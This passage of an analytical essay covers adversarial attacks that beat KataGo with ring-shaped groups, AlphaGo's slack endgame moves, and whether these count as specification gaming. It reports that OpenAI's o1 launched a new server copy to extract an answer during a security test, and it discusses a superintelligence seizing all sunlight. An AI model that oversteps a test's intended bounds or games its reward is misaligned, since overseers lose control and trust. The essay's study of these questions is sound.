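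Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because neither side may ever explore the positions that both misjudge. More training can therefore close a capability gap only if it includes those positions. Silver reported that ordinary self-play had removed AlphaZero's known delusions, but KataGo still misjudged rings after about 57 million training games because those games so rarely contained one that mattered. It improved quickly once Wu supplied examples, without any change to its objective.

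Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". In 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page still carried a related warning that one very small network may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races, even compared with other Go networks.

In 2026, KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that these networks analyse games much better at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It gives no results for rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested was a much earlier design, so its losses don't show how the new networks would do. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against them.

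## What writers on AI risk have concluded from these games

AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol started an argument about odd play and AI risk years before anyone trained a program to exploit KataGo. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for decades, posted his interpretation of the match while AlphaGo was winning the third game. He qualified it within days because Lee won the fourth.

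### Superhuman with bugs

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suspected that the early games had only looked close. Professionals thought Lee had been doing well until late in each game. Yudkowsky suggested that Lee's chances had been shrinking slowly for most of each game, through small errors that people missed because they were counting territory, which AlphaGo was not trying to maximize.

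He drew a lesson from this about what he calls instrumental efficiency. If a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional misjudged one of the moves, not that AlphaGo made a mistake. AlphaGo doesn't play perfectly, but on this view no human can tell where it goes wrong. He compared people who thought they had spotted its errors to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices.

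Game 1 fits this account quite well. Michael Redmond called the game very close while DeepMind's team could see that AlphaGo was winning. But the lesson applies only to the engine's own goal. A professional could correctly complain that a slack move threw away two points, and be mistaken only in thinking that they affected the result.

AlphaGo's answer to Lee's wedge in game 4 was a mistake even if the only goal was to win, since professionals soon found a better one. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that the loss at least partly invalidated it. He proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a machine is superhuman in some respects but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and wrote that this range might be wider than he had thought. In his view, AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", so most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people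 to understand, but a few were "actually stupid".

He wrote that MIRI had not thought much about systems like this. Their flaws depend on the details of how they were built, so he had found nothing general to say, and he expected them to matter only if AI did little to improve itself. He also believed that chess engines had left the window years earlier.

Yudkowsky didn't know whether AlphaGo had "a fundamental flaw versus a surface bug". The mistake at move 79 now looks more like a surface bug, because DeepMind apparently fixed it with more training. KataGo's trouble with rings looks more fundamental, because it persisted through tens of millions of self-play games and attackers found new versions of it after each repair. Kellin Pelrine's wins almost exactly match what Yudkowsky described, a human learner who understands a flaw and exploits it, although Pelrine needed a program to find the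 flaw. The window may be wide in the sense that the weakness exists, even if people have trouble finding it unaided.

The rings also complicate Yudkowsky's argument in the post that AI spends very little time near human level. He joked that programs had matched the best Go players for "a week in late January". The claim has held up well for ordinary play. Ten years later, the world's top player needed two extra stones to win two games out of three against KataGo. Yet Pelrine, an amateur, beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones, so no single scale of strength can account for both results.

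Others were more cautious from the start. Irpan (2016), in notes written after each game, objected to treating AlphaGo's first win as proof that it would win all five games or that human-level AI was only a few years away. Lee later won a game, so the first prediction was wrong.

Some of the researchers who attacked KataGo have since treated the ring attack as evidence about the safety of AI systems in general. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) argues that high average skill does not guarantee good play in the worst case, because a strategy simple enough for a person to follow consistently beat engines that no person could beat in normal play.

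The Go results support this for situations like the one tested, in which the attackers trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, could query its network as often as they liked, and lost nothing when an attempt failed. A deployed AI system may well face similar opponents, since anyone with a copy can practise on it. The results are weaker evidence for cases where the system adapts during the attack or the attacker gets only one try.

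### Would a superintelligence leave anything behind?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024), Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system has plenty of resources elsewhere, as people commonly claim. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

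The argument assumes the AI wants all the sunlight rather than a comfortable amount. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. Companies will keep building more tenacious systems because those solve harder problems and earn more. For example, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a server during a security test, but the server failed to start. The model found a way to launch a new copy and have it print the answer. A lazy AI might also build a successor that isn't lazy. An AI with many goals probably has at least one that it can always advance with a little more energy.

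He also uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example, since it fights for every pawn. He writes that one could imagine a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two once it is sure to win, but that this version is "not simpler to build".

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader replied that it sometimes is simpler. The first example was HexHex, a program trained somewhat like AlphaGo to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. HexHex's developers, quoted in the comments, report that it doesn't take the quickest path in a won game and that some people think it is "playing mean". Speed was not part of its objective. When the developers penalised long wins, either nothing changed or the program got worse.

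The same reader cited KataGo's early passes, but these are a poor example because KataGo misjudged the position and lost, rather than passing its way to an easy win.

A second reader added that Redmond had seen AlphaGo play carelessly in the endgame when it played against itself. This reader had heard that engines trained to maximise the margin are "quite vicious", but noted that AlphaGo, the most famous Go engine, played in a more relaxed way.

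The evidence from Go supports the two readers on the narrow question of what is simpler to build. A plain win-or-loss reward produced engines that ignore points. To build engines that value points, SAI's developers needed branched games and a second output, and Wu needed a carefully shaped score utility. Ignoring points did not make the engines weaker, since the Leela Zero network in SAI's blind comparison played more suboptimal moves than SAI and still won most of their games. Stockfish probably behaves differently because its evaluation uses a scale of roughly one unit per pawn, so an extra pawn usually still raises the evaluation of a position it is already winning.

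In 2016, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's small leads as an illustration of "edge instantiation", the tendency of highly optimised solutions to lie at odd extremes of the space of possibilities and to lack features that people consider normal. After game 4, he wondered whether the leads were just a quirk of Monte Carlo search. SAI's experiments suggest they were not. With the same search but an objective that valued points, SAI won as often against a weak opponent and by about ten more points a game. At least in those games, small leads were also not needed to maximise the chance of winning. Many ways of playing tied for the maximum, and the win-probability objective did not favour the tidy ones.

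It is harder to say whether a superintelligence would face such ties. AlphaGo's reward has a ceiling, so once every candidate move wins, it has nothing left to gain. An AI that values total energy, or anything it can make more of with energy, has no such ceiling. Giving up the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light that reaches Earth would always leave it slightly worse off, so a strict maximiser would take that light too. AlphaGo's endgames are not evidence against this part of the argument, because they come from an objective with a ceiling.

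A capped goal is closer to AlphaGo's, but a cap may not stop an AI from seeking more resources. Suppose an AI's goal is to complete one finite project, and it estimates a 99.9999% chance of success. If it strictly maximises that chance, it will still seek extra energy that would protect the project against some remote accident. AlphaGo could reach certainty because a game of Go ends after a few hundred moves under fixed rules and the opponent can only place stones, but few projects outside board games have such limits.

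The engines also played for safety, since some of the points that SAI gave up against copies of itself made its position more secure. An AI of this type would be careless with resources it had no use for but strict about anything that might affect its success. Whether it would treat Earth's sunlight as spare or as necessary for its security depends on its goal and on how certain of success it could become, and we can't learn either from Go.

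AlphaGo played strongly until it evaluated the game as won, and only then did its play become careless. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay about Stockfish's pawns had a similar argument. One said that a player who wants only to capture a few pawns can easily do so, and posted games in which they had taken five and six. Another replied that Stockfish was letting the player lose faster, and that a player who has lost can't pursue any other goal in the game. A third noted that the six-pawn game ended with two pawns for Stockfish and three for the player, so the player was only one pawn ahead.

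I find the second reader's answer fairly persuasive for the Go games too. AlphaGo gave its opponents points, but these were no use to them because AlphaGo still won. An engine that is indifferent to extra points is also as free to take them as to leave them, so we can't be sure it would leave the particular thing someone else needs.

A fourth reader sketched a version of Stockfish that would reliably give pawns away. Before each move, it would check that its evaluation was above +20 and would stay above +15 after the sacrifice. The reader thought this would work, but only because Stockfish can't rewrite itself. Yudkowsky has a similar worry that lazy systems might build diligent successors. Go engines can't be used to test this, since none can choose to build another engine.

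### Is a half-point win specification gaming?

The debate about sunlight concerns what an AI would do with a goal its designers never intended. Researchers call a milder and much more common version of that problem specification gaming. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues (2020), defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers and learns nothing.

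DeepMind's safety researchers distinguish specification problems, where the stated objective differs from what the designers want, from robustness problems, where the objective may be fine but the system fails at it under unfamiliar conditions or attack. Slack moves could only be a specification problem. AlphaGo's answer to the wedge and KataGo's loss of ring-shaped groups are robustness problems, because those engines failed at what they were rewarded for doing.

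The division is not sharp, because DeepMind's post uses "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. KataGo's self-play almost never produced a large ring of stones in danger of capture, so in this broad sense its specification was faulty too. Its play still wasn't specification gaming, because losing the ring failed the literal objective as well as the intended one.

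The post does discuss AlphaGo, but as a success. It cites move 37 of game 2 as an example of an agent finding something new that people want when the specification is right. It contrasts this with a robot that flipped a block over instead of stacking it, because its reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. DeepMind adds that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. The robot's trick and AlphaGo's move were both unexpected ways to raise a reward, but only AlphaGo's move gave the designers a result they wanted.

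Slack moves fit awkwardly in a list of specification gaming examples. Krakovna began collecting such examples in 2018, and her introductory post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the term to behaviour that is clearly a hack, excluding solutions that are merely suboptimal. The standard cases are much more blatant than a wasted endgame point. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a boat in a racing game that circled a harbour collecting points and repeatedly caught fire, and a tic-tac-toe program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. AlphaGo also satisfied the letter of its objective, but it did so by winning at Go itself.

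A 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois comes closer to connecting the two subjects. It shows a slide about move 167 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee just before turning to reward hacking, another name for much the same problem. Most observers thought the move was a mistake, but according to the slide, later analysis suggested that it greatly raised the probability of a very narrow win. The slide also quotes An Younggil's suggestion that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo may be a "declaration of victory".

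These two readings don't fit together well, because if AlphaGo was already certain enough to declare victory, no move could have raised its chances by much. An's reading seems better for a typical late slack move, but choosing between them for move 167 would require knowing the winrate before and after it. Either way, the lecturer apparently presents the move as an unconventional success rather than a hack.

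There is a straightforward case for calling the reward a success, because DeepMind wanted to win matches. Go programmers had chosen this reward deliberately, and DeepMind knew from the start that it ignored the margin of victory. On Krakovna and colleagues' definition, the intended outcome and the literal one were the same.

The opposing argument considers players who use an engine to review their games. They want to know which moves were good, and they count an eight-point blunder as a blunder even in a won position. If the engine rates a 2.5-point lead and a 10.5-point lead as equally certain wins, it can't show them the blunder. The reward that was adequate for a tournament is therefore inadequate for teaching, even though the network is the same.

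*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, counts the reward a system optimises as open to gaming if a change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the reward its users care about. If the users care about the expected margin, this formal definition covers a prudent trade, in which an engine gives up points for a slightly higher winrate. It doesn't cover a careless move that loses points and leaves the winrate unchanged, because such a move doesn't raise the engine's reward. Yet the careless moves are the ones players complained about, and many professionals would have made the prudent trade themselves.

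"Gaming" therefore seems too strong a word for most slack play, no matter whose wishes we judge it by. AlphaGo's reward left out the margin of victory, which some users cared about, but ignoring the margin did not earn AlphaGo any extra reward. Wu's score utility in KataGo is an attempt to take the margin into account.
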